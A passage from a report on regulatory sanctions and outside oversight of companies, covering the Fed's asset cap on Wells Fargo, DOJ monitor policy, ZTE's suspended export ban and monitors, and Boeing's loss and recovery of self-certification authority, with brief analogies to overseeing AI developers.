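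The chief executive, Tim Sloan, then asked the Fed for more time, saying the bank needed it to prepare a robust response. Two days earlier, he had given fellow board members other reasons. He wrote that his team was confident it could meet the deadline, but that a delay would let the bank's incoming chief risk officer look over the plan, making her less likely to recommend fundamental changes. He added that it would also show the Fed that the bank cared about more than lifting the cap. The second submission, in October 2018, still left out important parts of the programme and contained so many errors that the Fed thought they damaged its credibility.

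Sloan also resisted a proposal to answer three regulators' overlapping orders with one plan, because he did not want each agency to have a veto over lifting the cap. By January 2019, Fed staff had concluded that the bank was designing its reforms around the date by which it hoped to be free of the cap. When a large reward depends on passing a review, a company may put its effort into passing and be less willing to choose reforms that take longer but work better. The tactic failed at Wells Fargo because the Fed kept rejecting poor plans.

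Democrats wrote the 2020 investigation and the full committee did not adopt it, but the House Financial Services Committee's *Republican Staff Report on Wells Fargo* agreed with it on the main point. The bank routinely submitted incomplete plans and missed deadlines between 2016 and 2019, and it was no closer to satisfying its regulators when Sloan resigned in March 2019 than when he took over in 2016.

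The work was also far bigger than expected. *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment* (Levitt, 2025), a Bloomberg report based on interviews with more than a dozen people close to the bank and the Fed, describes a manager who looked into a customer's complaint about an account balance and found a pile of unopened deposit bags in a branch closet. The bank had no adequate system to ensure that staff processed such deposits promptly, and it had thousands of procedures to check for similar gaps. Under Charlie Scharf, who became chief executive in 2019, it hired thousands of people to map and fix these procedures. Executives had to defend their fixes before an internal panel that scored the work from 1 to 100, and had to redo some of it if the score was too low.

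Some of the delay came from the order, which used a sanction nobody had used before. The bank and the Fed spent months working out what it meant to "adopt and implement" a plan. Sloan complained in 2018 that Fed staff wanted to see reforms in operation before approving the plans, whereas he thought the order left that judgment to the outside reviewers. The reforms also took years to carry out. Banking Dive reported that Wells Fargo was still making the changes and going through the outside review two years after the Fed approved an overhaul plan.

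Wells Fargo had earlier restricted what an outside reviewer could see. Under separate 2016 settlements with two other regulators, the bank hired the accounting firm Grant Thornton to examine its sales practices, then withheld board minutes and some of Sloan's emails as legally privileged. One of the firm's representatives told regulators that he would be uncomfortable giving an opinion without them. When a regulator later relayed a claim that the missing documents had made no difference to the review, another representative answered that "we do not know what we do not know". The regulator concluded that their absence had affected the firm's testing and its view of what had caused the scandal. TD Bank's plea agreement could allow the same problem because it also lets the bank withhold privileged documents.

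### What the cap cost

On the day of the order, Wells Fargo estimated that the cap would reduce its 2018 profit by $300 million to $400 million (Schroeder and LaCapra 2018, *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues*, Reuters). Banking Dive reported an estimate that the bank had missed $4 billion in profits by 2020. Levitt puts the figure at about $36 billion after seven years, or roughly $5 billion a year, more than ten times the bank's first estimate.

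These larger figures depend on a guess about how fast Wells Fargo would have grown without the cap. The 2020 estimate assumes growth at the industry average, and the 2025 one assumes growth in line with the bank's main rivals. Risk.net's *Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead* found that the other large US banks increased their assets by between 18.5% and 141.8% from the end of 2017 to early 2025. But a bank in the middle of a scandal might have lost customers even without the cap, so $36 billion is probably too high. Even half of that would be several times the roughly $5 billion the bank paid in penalties, settlements and redress over the unauthorized accounts.

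Wells Fargo also had to pay for the reforms. By 2024 it was spending $2.5 billion a year more on risk and control than in 2018 and had added 10,000 staff in that area, according to The Daily Upside's *Wells Fargo's Costly Asset Cap Likely to Be Lifted in 2025*. Unlike the missed profits, much of this spending bought controls that the bank should already have had.

The cap also did some harm to the public. When the government asked banks to distribute emergency loans to small businesses in 2020, Wells Fargo calculated that it could lend only $10 billion before reaching the cap. The Fed agreed to a narrow, temporary exception. By the time the first $349 billion of the programme ran out, days later, the bank had arranged only about $120 million of loans. The FDA had made similar exceptions for essential drugs. Regulators need to make exceptions less often under a growth cap than under a ban,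 because a cap lets existing services continue, but it can still prevent a company from expanding when the public needs it to.

Investors learned to fear the asset cap only after they had seen how long it could last. In the months after the 2018 order, more analysts raised their ratings of Wells Fargo than lowered them. In October 2024, an analyst asked Citigroup's chief executive whether her bank was under a secret asset cap. She answered vaguely at first, and Citigroup's shares had fallen 5% by the time she clearly denied it.

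### The Fed lets go

The Federal Reserve's *Order Removing Growth Restriction in Cease and Desist Order Issued Upon Consent* is dated May 30, 2025, and the Fed made it public on June 3. The Federal Reserve (2025) said it had completed its own assessment of Wells Fargo's management and risk controls in addition to considering the outside review. Jerome Powell, the Fed's chair, had promised in 2018 that the full board of governors would vote on lifting the cap, which made it harder for staff to lift it quietly.

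The bank had a long record of other violations. In a letter to the Fed posted by Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, lawmakers listed several, including a failure to act in the best interest of investment clients that had led to a $35 million fine. The timing of the release also looked politically suspicious. American Banker's *Wells Fargo fully sheds Fed's massive 2018 enforcement order* counts 12 enforcement actions against the bank from the 2010s, and most of them ended after President Trump returned to office in January 2025, seven within five months.

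A friendlier administration may have sped up the last steps in lifting Wells Fargo's growth cap, but it does not explain the years of work before them. Wells Fargo had sent the outside review to the Fed before the 2024 election. Michael Barr, who had led bank supervision under President Biden, also accepted the result. In *Statement on Wells Fargo Asset Cap Termination by Governor Michael S. Barr* (Barr, 2025), he credited focused management, a strong board and strict supervision, and warned that all three would have to continue.

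The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of the order on March 5, 2026, after the second outside review. The bank had already grown to $2.08 trillion in assets by the end of 2025. It remained under one public enforcement action, a 2024 agreement with the OCC over its anti-money-laundering controls. The Fed's order had covered risk management across the whole company, so the OCC's finding of weaknesses in such an important part of it six years later is awkward. The outside reviews established that the bank had met the Fed's conditions, but not that all its controls were sound.

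TD Bank received both a monitor and a cap in October 2024. Prosecutors required the monitor, and the OCC capped the combined assets of TD's two US banks at about $434 billion. The OCC can also make the banks shrink by up to 7% for each year in which they fail to meet its requirements on time, so TD could lose existing business, whereas Wells Fargo at first risked only its growth. Both measures were still in force at the end of 2025. The monitor will stay until at least late 2027 unless prosecutors release the bank early, and the cap has no fixed end date. Because the OCC is separate from the prosecutors, a favourable certificate from the monitor would not oblige it to lift the cap.

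### When prosecutors think a monitor is worth it

The Justice Department has never required a monitor in every serious case. A 2008 memorandum by Craig Morford, then acting deputy attorney general, told prosecutors to weigh the likely benefit to the company and the public against the cost and the effect on the business. Later officials kept that test but varied in how readily they imposed monitors. The department's Fraud Section imposed five monitors in 2022, none in 2023 or 2024 and one in 2025, according to Mondaq's *Building Trust From Day One*. The count leaves out monitors that other parts of the department required, such as TD Bank's, but it suggests that the Fraud Section had largely stopped imposing monitors before the policy changed.

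The change came on May 12, 2025, when Galeotti, then head of the Criminal Division, issued the memorandum whose selection rules TD Bank's case has already illustrated. It also gives prosecutors four questions to consider before they require a monitor at all:

- Could the company commit another crime that would significantly harm US interests, and would a monitor make that less likely?
- Can a regulator supervise the company well enough without one?
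- How good are the company's compliance programme and culture at the time of the settlement?
- Has the company tested its new controls, and can it keep testing and updating them itself?

Before it settles, a company can replace the managers responsible, discipline employees, or hire its own consultants, and prosecutors may then decide that a monitor would add little. This sensibly rewards early reform, but it also gives weight to reviewers whom the company chose and instructed. Ranbaxy had paid for such reviewers while it continued to sell adulterated drugs.

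Galeotti's main concern is cost. He writes that monitors can impose "substantial expense" and interfere with lawful business, and that prosecutors should never use them as a punishment. When prosecutors require a monitor, they must cap its hourly rates. The monitor must submit a budget for the whole job with the first work plan, and prosecutors must approve an updated estimate before each review begins. To charge more, the monitor must show that the extra work is necessary. The company, the monitor and prosecutors must also meet at least twice a year, partly to keep the monitor from overreaching. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *US Department of Justice Releases New Corporate Monitor Policy* (2025) lists the cost limits and the meetings among the most notable changes, and finds that the core of the older policy remains.

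A good argument for cost limits is that the company pays the monitor but cannot easily dismiss one, and a monitor who bills by the hour has a reason to keep finding things to examine. But a monitor has to write the first budget before seeing much of the company. Even Scharf and his deputies, who ran Wells Fargo, were repeatedly shocked by what they found there. A monitor who finds something similar can ask for more money, but now has to persuade prosecutors who have instructions to keep costs down.

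Galeotti also thinks company leaders have a powerful incentive to comply even without a monitor, because they must sign a certificate at the end of any such settlement. The certificate probably deters outright lies, but it is less useful against executives who are too optimistic or don't know what is happening below them. In March 2019 Sloan told Congress that Wells Fargo was in compliance with the plans that two of its regulators required. Immediately after he testified, one of those regulators, the OCC, publicly said it was disappointed with the bank's performance.

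The bank cases give a less clear answer to the question about regulators. Wells Fargo had no criminal monitor in 2018, and the Fed eventually got the reforms it wanted through its own supervision and outside reviews. That supports Galeotti's view that a capable regulator can make a monitor unnecessary. But the Fed had spent five years sending the bank ineffective letters, and it succeeded only after it found a penalty the bank could not absorb. Galeotti allows for this, since he treats crimes a company committed under a regulator's supervision as a reason to impose a monitor. On that test, HSBC and TD Bank would both still be strong candidates for a monitor.

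The new policy also applied to companies that had already settled. Galeotti ordered a review of all existing agreements to see which should end early, and the department had begun ending those whose terms it considered fully met, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Criminal Division Updates Part 1*. Six months later, Compliance Week's *Assessing the impact of the DOJ's monitorship policy six months in* found that prosecutors had released some companies from their monitors early and kept others under supervision. The 2025 amendment that let NatWest Markets carry out much of its own review is part of the same shift.

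Ending a monitorship early makes sense when the company has finished the work, because further reviews then cost money and find little. It is harder to justify when the main change is in the government's view of monitors. A five-year agreement will always span a presidential election, and a company that expects more lenient prosecutors may decide to do the minimum and wait. The HSBC ruling makes this problem worse for deferred prosecution agreements. A judge has no general power to supervise such an agreement, and the public usually cannot read the monitor's reports, so outsiders have little way to tell whether prosecutors released a company because it had reformed.

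## Export control: ZTE's suspended ban, monitor and probation

The case of ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, shows what happens when an authority carries out its threat, which prosecutors never did by reviving the charges against HSBC. In March 2017 the Commerce Department imposed a seven-year ban on supplying ZTE with American goods but suspended it on condition of good behaviour. It put the ban into force in April 2018, and ZTE halted its main operations within weeks. President Trump then had the department lift the ban in exchange for a tougher settlement.

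### The 2017 settlement

In 2011 ZTE's legal department wrote a memorandum on how to evade the US embargo on Iran, and the chief executive approved it. The company then won hundreds of millions of dollars of Iranian business supplying routers, microprocessors and servers from the United States. It also shipped equipment illegally to North Korea. During the investigation, ZTE made false statements to the government through its outside lawyers, who did not know they were false. In early 2016 it formed a team of employees to destroy or doctor records of its recent Iranian business before the lawyers and forensic accountants could see them. Team members had to sign a confidentiality agreement with a penalty of one million yuan (about $150,000) for breaking it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, set out this history in its *Order Activating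 Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*.

ZTE admitted 380 violations of export rules and pleaded guilty to three felonies. The penalties came to $1.19 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary of Commerce Wilbur L. Ross, Jr. Announces $1.19 Billion Penalty* (2017). BIS suspended $300 million of that for seven years, so ZTE paid about $892 million.

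The suspended ban was a much bigger threat than the suspended fine because ZTE relied on American components for its phones and network gear. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out the terms of the ban, formally called a denial order, in its *Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation and ZTE Kangxun Telecommunications Ltd*. A company under a denial order may not deal in any goods, software or technology exported from the United States. Nobody else may supply the company with them or service the American equipment it already has. BIS can therefore enforce the order against suppliers, without needing any power inside China.

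To keep the ban suspended, ZTE had to pay its penalties on time, submit six audits, obey export law, keep to its plea agreement and answer BIS's questions truthfully. If it broke any of these conditions, BIS could collect the $300 million, activate the ban, or both.

The guilty plea also brought three years of criminal probation under a monitor. Under the plea agreement, the Department of Justice was to pick the monitor from three candidates whom ZTE proposed, much as it later did with TD Bank. *ZTE Update* (Monahan, Snyder and colleagues, 2017) reports that Judge Ed Kinkeade, who had the case in Dallas, rejected the monitor the two sides had agreed on and appointed James Stanton, a former Texas state judge. Kinkeade also gave the court the Justice Department's role in writing the work plan and settling disputes. Judge John Gleeson had tried to supervise HSBC's agreement in a similar way,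 and an appeals court overruled him four months after Kinkeade's changes. Kinkeade had a stronger legal basis, because courts do supervise probation. His choice of monitor also determined BIS's auditor for the first three years, because BIS had agreed to use the same person.

### How ZTE triggered the ban

ZTE lost the suspension of its ban because it made false statements to the government about disciplining employees. In November 2016, it wrote that it was disciplining employees involved in the violations. In July 2017, four months into its probation, it sent a second letter confirming that it had disciplined nine of them. The two letters covered 39 people. On February 2, 2018, BIS asked for a status report on all of them, including their pay and bonuses. On March 6, ZTE's lawyers admitted by telephone that the letters contained false statements. ZTE had not issued the reprimands until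 about a month after BIS asked, and all but one of the employees concerned had received their 2016 bonuses.

BIS notified ZTE on March 13 that it proposed to activate the ban. ZTE replied that it could not have lied on purpose, because it would not have risked a ban that would "effectively destroy the Company" just to avoid sending out reprimands and cutting some bonuses. It wanted BIS to wait until an internal investigation could explain why the false statements were made. BIS refused, because the statements were false whatever the reason for them, and because ZTE had taken irrational risks throughout the government's investigation. BIS also decided against collecting the suspended fine instead. It reasoned that if paying $892 million had not made ZTE truthful, another $300 million probably wouldn't either. On April 15, 72 days after its request for information, BIS activated the full seven-year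 ban, which it could do without a court's permission.

ZTE's question was self-serving, but it matters to anyone designing a suspended penalty, because the threat of the penalty is supposed to make this kind of lie irrational. One likely answer is that whoever approved the letters did not expect anyone to check them. BIS had taken the first letter on trust for 14 months. The employees had also been carrying out a scheme that the chief executive had approved, which may have made them awkward to punish. Even a ruinous penalty does little to deter people who think they will not be caught, and a single request for payroll records was enough to catch ZTE.

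### The president steps in

ZTE suspended operations and warned that it might not survive, according to TechRadar's *US court demands ZTE is monitored for a further two years*. On May 13, four weeks after the order, Trump wrote on Twitter that too many jobs in China had been lost and that the Commerce Department "has been instructed to get it done", quoted in Radical Compliance's *FAQs on ZTE's Compliance Settlement*. The Chinese government had raised the ban in trade talks. Trump also cited the harm to ZTE's American suppliers, according to IR Global's *Export Ban on Chinese Company to be Lifted in Light of Fine*.

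ZTE and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) signed a replacement agreement in June. ZTE had to pay $1 billion and place another $400 million in escrow at an American bank before BIS would lift the ban. ZTE did both, and BIS's *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) lifted the seven-year ban on July 13, after 89 days.

The new terms, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Superseding Settlement Agreement*, were stricter than the old ones in almost every respect.

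| Term | March 2017 | June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Total penalty owed to BIS | $661 million | $1.761 billion, including $361 million already paid |
| Suspended part of the penalty | $300 million, which BIS could collect only in full | $400 million in escrow, which BIS can collect in full or in part |
| Suspended ban | Seven years | Ten years |
| Outside reviewer for BIS | The court's monitor for three years, then an auditor from a list that ZTE proposes | A coordinator whom BIS selects, for ten years |
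| What the reviewer does about an unreported violation | Normally tells ZTE's top lawyer, and goes to BIS if ZTE has not done so within 14 business days | Promptly tells both BIS and ZTE |
| Audits | Six | Nine |
| Departures | Four employees, under the plea agreement | Both boards and all senior leaders, within 30 days |

The special compliance coordinator is an unusually strong monitor. The coordinator reports equally to BIS and to ZTE's chief executive and board, at least quarterly in the first year and twice a year after that. ZTE pays for the coordinator and an expected staff of at least six, but only BIS can remove the coordinator, and BIS makes the final decision if ZTE objects to something the coordinator wants to do. ZTE may not hire the coordinator or any of the staff for five years after the order ends. The Justice Department had asked for only a two-year restriction on hiring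 the court's monitor.

ZTE also agreed not to claim legal privilege over compliance records that the coordinator asks to see. This concession could be valuable, since Wells Fargo had used privilege to keep board minutes from Grant Thornton. However, the same clause also provides that ZTE does not have to waive any privilege. Separately, BIS gained the right to check where American goods ended up inside China without going through its arrangement with the Chinese commerce ministry.

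Members of Congress wanted the ban back because they considered ZTE a threat to national security. The Express Tribune reported in June that the Senate was about to vote on a defence bill amendment to block the settlement. Trump reached a deal with lawmakers in July to drop the plan, according to The Washington Times (2018). *The strange case of US v. ZTE*, an academic study of the court materials and officials' speeches, concludes that the president weakened the enforcement of US sanctions by intervening in a quasi-judicial matter.

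That criticism is fair, but ZTE was still punished heavily. The $1 billion it paid to end the ban was more than it had paid for years of smuggling and obstruction, and its directors and senior executives lost their posts. Other companies could reasonably conclude that a firm might survive lying to BIS, though it would pay a very large sum and its leaders would be replaced. They could also see that it helps to have a government willing to raise the matter in trade talks, which most companies lack.

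Politics also affected the choice of coordinator. The agreement gave BIS 30 days to select one, but the Commerce Department made its first offer on August 15, more than a month late. The offer went to Peter Lichtenbaum, a former head of export administration at the department. Voice of America's *US Commerce's Ross Picks ZTE Monitor After Rejecting 'Never Trump' Lawyer* reports that the department withdrew the offer two days later because Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had learned that Lichtenbaum signed a 2016 letter saying he would never vote for Trump. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2018) then named Roscoe Howard, a former federal prosecutor. Howard may have been a good choice, but a loyalty test has nothing to do with export controls and shrinks the pool of candidates who know the field.

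### Two overseers for one company

From August 2018 ZTE had two outside overseers, Stanton for the court and Howard for BIS. Fox (2018) wrote in June that the arrangement had raised fears of a clash of ideas and authority. The Commerce Department seems to have wanted its own overseer partly because it did not trust the court's. Sources told Reuters, in a report carried by Voice of America, that a key reason for the second post was to have a qualified person reporting directly to the department. Stanton's past work included personal injury cases. *Reuters, Dow Jones move to unseal ZTE case records* reports that he had no experience in US export controls when Kinkeade, who described himself as Stanton's mentor, appointed him.

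Stanton hired two specialist firms in June 2017 to help him assess ZTE's compliance. They left in late August after clashing with him over his approach. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Stanton had at first restricted the firms' access to ZTE's documents and officials, according to The Express Tribune. Reuters could not establish exactly why they left.

In October 2018 Kinkeade ruled that ZTE's false statements had also violated its criminal probation. He extended the probation and Stanton's term by two years, to March 22, 2022, and gave Stanton the same powers as Howard, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. Court Extends ZTE Compliance Monitor's Term to 2022* (2018). For about three and a half years, ZTE paid two teams with equal powers to examine the same export controls. Stanton sometimes billed ZTE millions of dollars a month, according to sources quoted by Reuters.

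The two authorities gave different accounts of who had caught ZTE lying. BIS credited its own request for information. In *United States of America v. ZTE Corporation* (2022), Judge Kinkeade of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas credited the monitor's team. BIS's account is more convincing because it gives dates and matches ZTE's own admissions, while the judge referred to a duty to fire the board that was not in the original plea agreement. Both accounts could be partly right, since BIS received Stanton's first audit report in January 2018 and sent its request in early February, so something in the report may have prompted the request.

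The public cannot check, because Stanton's reports are sealed. So are nearly all the other filings and hearings in the case, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *United States v. ZTE Corporation*. The organization filed a motion to unseal them in June 2022 for Reuters and Dow Jones, and argued that the monitor's reported personal tie to the judge made openness more important. In the HSBC case, the Second Circuit had suggested that the public has a better claim to a monitor's reports when a court has a continuing role. ZTE's court had as large a role as a court can have, and it still kept the reports secret. (Kinkeade sits in Texas, where the Second Circuit's rulings do not bind him.)

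### The court runs out of penalties

In March 2021 a grand jury in Georgia indicted the director of a ZTE laboratory in New Jersey for conspiracy to commit visa fraud. The laboratory had brought in Chinese scientists on visas that required them to work at Georgia Tech in Atlanta. Door records showed that they rarely or never entered the Georgia Tech laboratory. Some were living in apartments that ZTE paid for in New Jersey, more than 850 miles away. ZTE was on probation for three felonies and had promised to commit no more, but it did not tell the court about the indictment.

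ZTE argued at a hearing in March 2022 that a parent company is not responsible for what a subsidiary does. That defence failed largely because the 2017 plea agreement had expressly covered subsidiaries. Judge Kinkeade found, under the lower standard of proof that applies to probation, that ZTE had taken part in the conspiracy, but he let the probation end on schedule on March 22.

Kinkeade credited ZTE's new management and its real progress on compliance. The company had almost no compliance programme in 2017 and now had one at the parent company and every subsidiary it controlled, though he doubted how well they worked. But he had little left to threaten ZTE with, because it had already paid the maximum fine and the 2018 extension had brought its probation to five years, normally the longest term the law allows for a felony. An individual in the same position could have gone to prison, but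 nobody had settled whether a court could revoke a company's probation at that point and sentence it again. He wrote that a company with nothing more to lose develops a "cavalier attitude", and that he had seen some of this in ZTE over the previous year.

He also had reservations about the change of leadership. BIS had forced out the senior executives in 2018, but they had picked their own successors. The monitor told him that many of the ousted executives were still involved in ZTE's subsidiaries and affiliates in 2022. The 2018 agreement prohibits ZTE from rehiring the people it had to dismiss, although BIS can grant exemptions.

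The monitor had raised three further problems, all closer to the original offence than visa fraud. ZTE had not set up compliance programmes at every subsidiary and affiliate, had not corrected improper exports of controlled goods, and relied on compliance software that was untested or flawed. The Justice Department told the court that it was not in a position to prove any of these and that BIS's coordinator was the right person to investigate them. Kinkeade therefore ruled only on the visa fraud. If ZTE had had a single overseer, somebody would have had to decide whether the export problems were violations, but the prosecutors could leave that question to BIS, which was not in the courtroom.

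Fox Business' *China's ZTE exits probation after US court ruling* noted that ZTE was still subject to the 2018 settlement, although Rubio (2022), then a senator, complained to both departments that the ruling had let the company "off the hook". The settlement's coordinator, escrow and suspended ban all run until 2028. The settlement also requires ZTE to comply with its plea agreement, which prohibited new felonies. Kinkeade's finding therefore seems to have given BIS grounds to take some of the escrow money or even to activate the ban again.

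### Why the ban worked and could not last

Within 54 days, the ban got ZTE to remove its leaders and accept ten years of close supervision, which $892 million in penalties had not done. ZTE agreed because it could not operate without American parts. For the same reason, the government could not keep the ban in place for long. Much of the harm fell on ZTE's workers and American suppliers, who had done nothing wrong and had powerful advocates. By contrast, the Fed kept its cap on Wells Fargo for seven years, partly because the bank's existing customers hardly noticed it. A government that cut off a widely used AI service would probably face pressure to restore it just as quickly as the ZTE ban was lifted.

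Under the 2017 order, BIS could activate a ban of any length up to seven years. It chose the full seven without naming anything ZTE could do to end the ban, so any relief was bound to look like a retreat. If BIS had announced in April that the ban would last until ZTE replaced its leaders and accepted a coordinator, the June settlement would have looked like the sanction working as planned. Such a ban might have frightened ZTE a little less, but BIS would not have had to defend a seven-year shutdown that few people expected to last. The 2018 agreement solves part of this problem because BIS can now take, for example, $10 million from the escrow account for a minor breach and keep the ban for a serious one.

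BIS has continued to use suspended bans, with much lighter supervision. In 2023 it fined Seagate Technology, an American maker of disk drives, $300 million for violating export controls against Huawei, another Chinese telecoms company, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Cadence Pleads Guilty, Fined for Illegal Chip Design Tech Exports to China* (2025). That settlement also included mandatory audits and a suspended ban. Cadence, which makes chip design software, admitted 61 violations in 2025 and agreed to two outside audits covering its compliance through 2028. It could lose its export privileges if it fails to pay or to complete the audits, according to DLA Piper (2025). This trigger is narrower than ZTE's and probably easier to apply, because a missed audit is much harder to dispute than a false statement.

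In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American maker of chip manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) about $252.5 million over illegal shipments worth $126 million. It also accepted a three-year suspended ban and two internal audits of its China-related sales, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026). The fine was twice the value of the shipments, the legal maximum, so BIS could make the settlement harsher only by adding non-monetary penalties. No coordinator will test what the company reports, so BIS will depend heavily on the company's internal audits and annual certifications. BIS (2026) also noted that the compliance staff and senior executives responsible for the shipments no longer work at the company. BIS can verify their departure more easily than it could verify ZTE's reprimands,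 if it asks for the records early this time.

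## Aircraft: Boeing's loss of the right to certify its own planes

Applied Materials has to audit itself as part of its punishment, whereas Boeing's punishment was to lose part of its longstanding right to check its own planes on the government's behalf. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificate for its 737 MAX in 2019 and its 787 in 2022. Boeing did not fully regain that authority until July 2026. Prosecutors meanwhile pursued a criminal case over what Boeing had hidden from the FAA. In 2025 they accepted a compliance consultant instead of the monitor they had earlier insisted on.

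### Delegated certification

Under delegated certification, a regulator lets a company certify its own products on the regulator's behalf. The FAA delegates tasks such as issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a newly built plane is safe to operate. At Boeing, a unit within the company does this work. FAA (2026) describes the unit as an independent group that represents the agency, although its members are Boeing employees.

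By the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing was certifying 96% of the plane's parts itself, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper that proposes outside audits of AI developers. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees who were supposed to represent the FAA perceived "undue pressure" from management, and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. A 2020 law limited self-certification of safety-critical systems and strengthened whistleblower protections.

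Like Boeing's employees, staff who test a frontier AI developer's models know the product better than any outsider but work for the company that wants to release it. *Frontier AI Auditing* concludes that AI auditors must therefore be independent third parties. Boeing's employees, however, were using authority that belonged to the FAA, so the FAA could take it back. An AI developer usually tests its models without any authority delegated by a regulator, so the regulator has none to withdraw.

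### What Boeing hid from the FAA

The 737 MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, which made its nose pitch up during one unusual type of high-speed turn. Boeing added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. At first MCAS could activate only in that type of turn, at roughly 0.6 to 0.8 times the speed of sound. Boeing later extended the range down to 0.2, which covered nearly all of the plane's flying, including around takeoff and landing.

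Two FAA groups needed to know about the change. Boeing told the one that judged whether the plane was airworthy, but not the one that decided how much training pilots needed. Boeing wanted the training group to require only a computer course of a few hours, because simulator training would have made the plane less attractive to airlines. In November 2016 one of Boeing's technical pilots discovered the change in a simulator and wrote to a colleague, "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Boeing admitted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) that the two then knowingly kept the change from the training group.

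Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Prosecutors said they had no evidence to argue that Boeing's deception played a role in the crashes, according to ABC News' *US judge rejects Boeing's plea deal in a conspiracy case*.

The criminal case therefore concerned the sharing of information, and delegation only indirectly. The technical pilots were not in the Boeing group that dealt with the FAA on airworthiness, and one part of the FAA already had information that the other lacked, so taking away Boeing's right to issue certificates could not have fixed the problem.

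### The FAA takes over, and a panel blows out

The FAA began issuing the 737 MAX certificates itself in 2019, as the planes were returning to service after the crashes. In 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production quality problems.

In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The plane had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that hold the panel in place, according to the Oman Observer's *Boeing can increase 737 Max production*. The FAA had been issuing every 737 MAX certificate for more than four years, so it must have certified this plane too.

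Whoever signs the certificate depends heavily on Boeing's paperwork. To apply for it, Boeing states, based on its build records, that it has inspected the plane and found it airworthy. Mechanics who remove a part are supposed to create a record that prompts someone to check the reinstallation. Without that record, a final inspection may miss a faulty reinstallation. Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026) reports that accident investigators found gaps in Boeing's quality checks and ineffective FAA oversight of how the company removed and reinstalled parts. The FAA had taken formal or informal action against Boeing over its removals policy many times since 2019.

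After the blowout, the FAA limited Boeing to 38 new 737 MAX planes a month. Like the Fed's cap on Wells Fargo, this reduced the company's future sales without taking existing products away from anyone. It also addressed a cause of the defects, because a slower line leaves more time to do each step in order. Boeing's executives had prioritized moving planes through the factory over reducing "out-of-sequence" work, in which mechanics go back to finish or correct an earlier step and may have to remove parts already installed.

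The cap had little effect on Boeing at first. Investigations and a strike kept 2024 production well below the limit of 38 planes a month, according to Newsday, and Boeing reached it only in the second quarter of 2025. In September, FAA head Bryan Bedford was still declining to raise the cap. AVweb's *FAA Holds Firm on Boeing 737 MAX Production Cap* reports that he said the review might not be as fast as Boeing would like.

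### Giving the authority back in stages

The FAA returned authority and raised the cap separately, so it could keep one restriction while it relaxed the other.

| Date | FAA decision | Basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| September 29, 2025 | Boeing may issue certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 planes, in alternating weeks with the FAA | A review of Boeing's production quality |
| October 17, 2025 | 737 MAX cap rises from 38 to 42 a month | Inspectors' reviews of the production lines |
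| May 2026 | Boeing may build 47 a month | FAA approval; Boeing says it uses its own safety risk assessments to judge when it is ready for a higher rate |
| July 20, 2026 | Boeing may issue all 737 MAX and 787 certificates | Eight months of comparable findings in Boeing's weeks and the FAA's |

FAA (2025) argued that sharing the certificates would free its inspectors to watch critical assembly stages, check that mechanics followed the approved design, and see whether employees could report problems without retaliation. The blowout supports this argument, because an inspector is more likely to notice missing bolts while the panel is open than after the plane is finished. Yamat and Funk (2025) report that the inspectors reviewed the production lines extensively before the FAA raised the cap to 42. The agency said the increase would not change how it oversaw Boeing (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution,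 *FAA allows Boeing to increase 737 Max production*, 2025).

Alternating weeks let the FAA compare Boeing's checks directly with its own, which the authorities supervising Ranbaxy, HSBC and ZTE could not do with those companies. The same factories built the planes in both sets of weeks, so if Boeing's unit had been more lenient, the findings should have differed. But Boeing knew it was being tested and which weeks were its own, and both sets of inspectors could have missed a defect that wasn't in the build records. The FAA also announced that the findings were "comparable" without publishing the numbers.

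The FAA's capacity is also a concern. FLYING's *DOT Audit* reports that in 2024 the Transportation Department's inspector general called the FAA's oversight of 737 and 787 production "not effective" and made 16 recommendations. Reuters' *US watchdog criticizes FAA oversight of Boeing production* adds that the FAA's audits were not thorough enough to find important defects on Boeing's production line. According to Bloomberg Government's *FAA Inspector Shortage Threatens Air Safety, Watchdog Warns*, the deputy inspector general testified in March 2026 that the agency had too few inspectors to easily complete all its required inspections, and that it sometimes inspected remotely what an inspector should see in person. Returning certification work to Boeing eases the shortage, so it is harder to be sure that quality was the FAA's only reason for doing it.

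By late 2026 Boeing was struggling to use the freedom it had regained. It had approval to build 47 planes a month (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026, *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow*), but in November it was still trying to increase production from 42, held back by delays in making wings. It hopes to reach 52 a month in 2027 (CAPA, *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*). The FAA still has to audit a new 737 production line before Boeing can deliver planes from it (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*).

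Problems with records have also continued to surface. In November 2026 the FAA ordered inspections of 787s because records of production checks were missing, which raised the possibility that lightning could ignite a fuel tank (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Orders 787 Inspections Over Missing Boeing Records*). Boeing may have built those planes before it regained its authority, so the order does not show that the FAA restored that authority too soon. Later that month the inspector general opened a new audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers and their suppliers.

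The FAA also fined Boeing $3.1 million for 737 production and safety violations. *Boeing’s $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed* (Ryan, 2026) reported the payment in September 2026. A fine that small could hardly influence a company of Boeing's size. The FAA had much more leverage through its control over how many planes Boeing could build and who could certify them.

### Prosecutors start without a monitor

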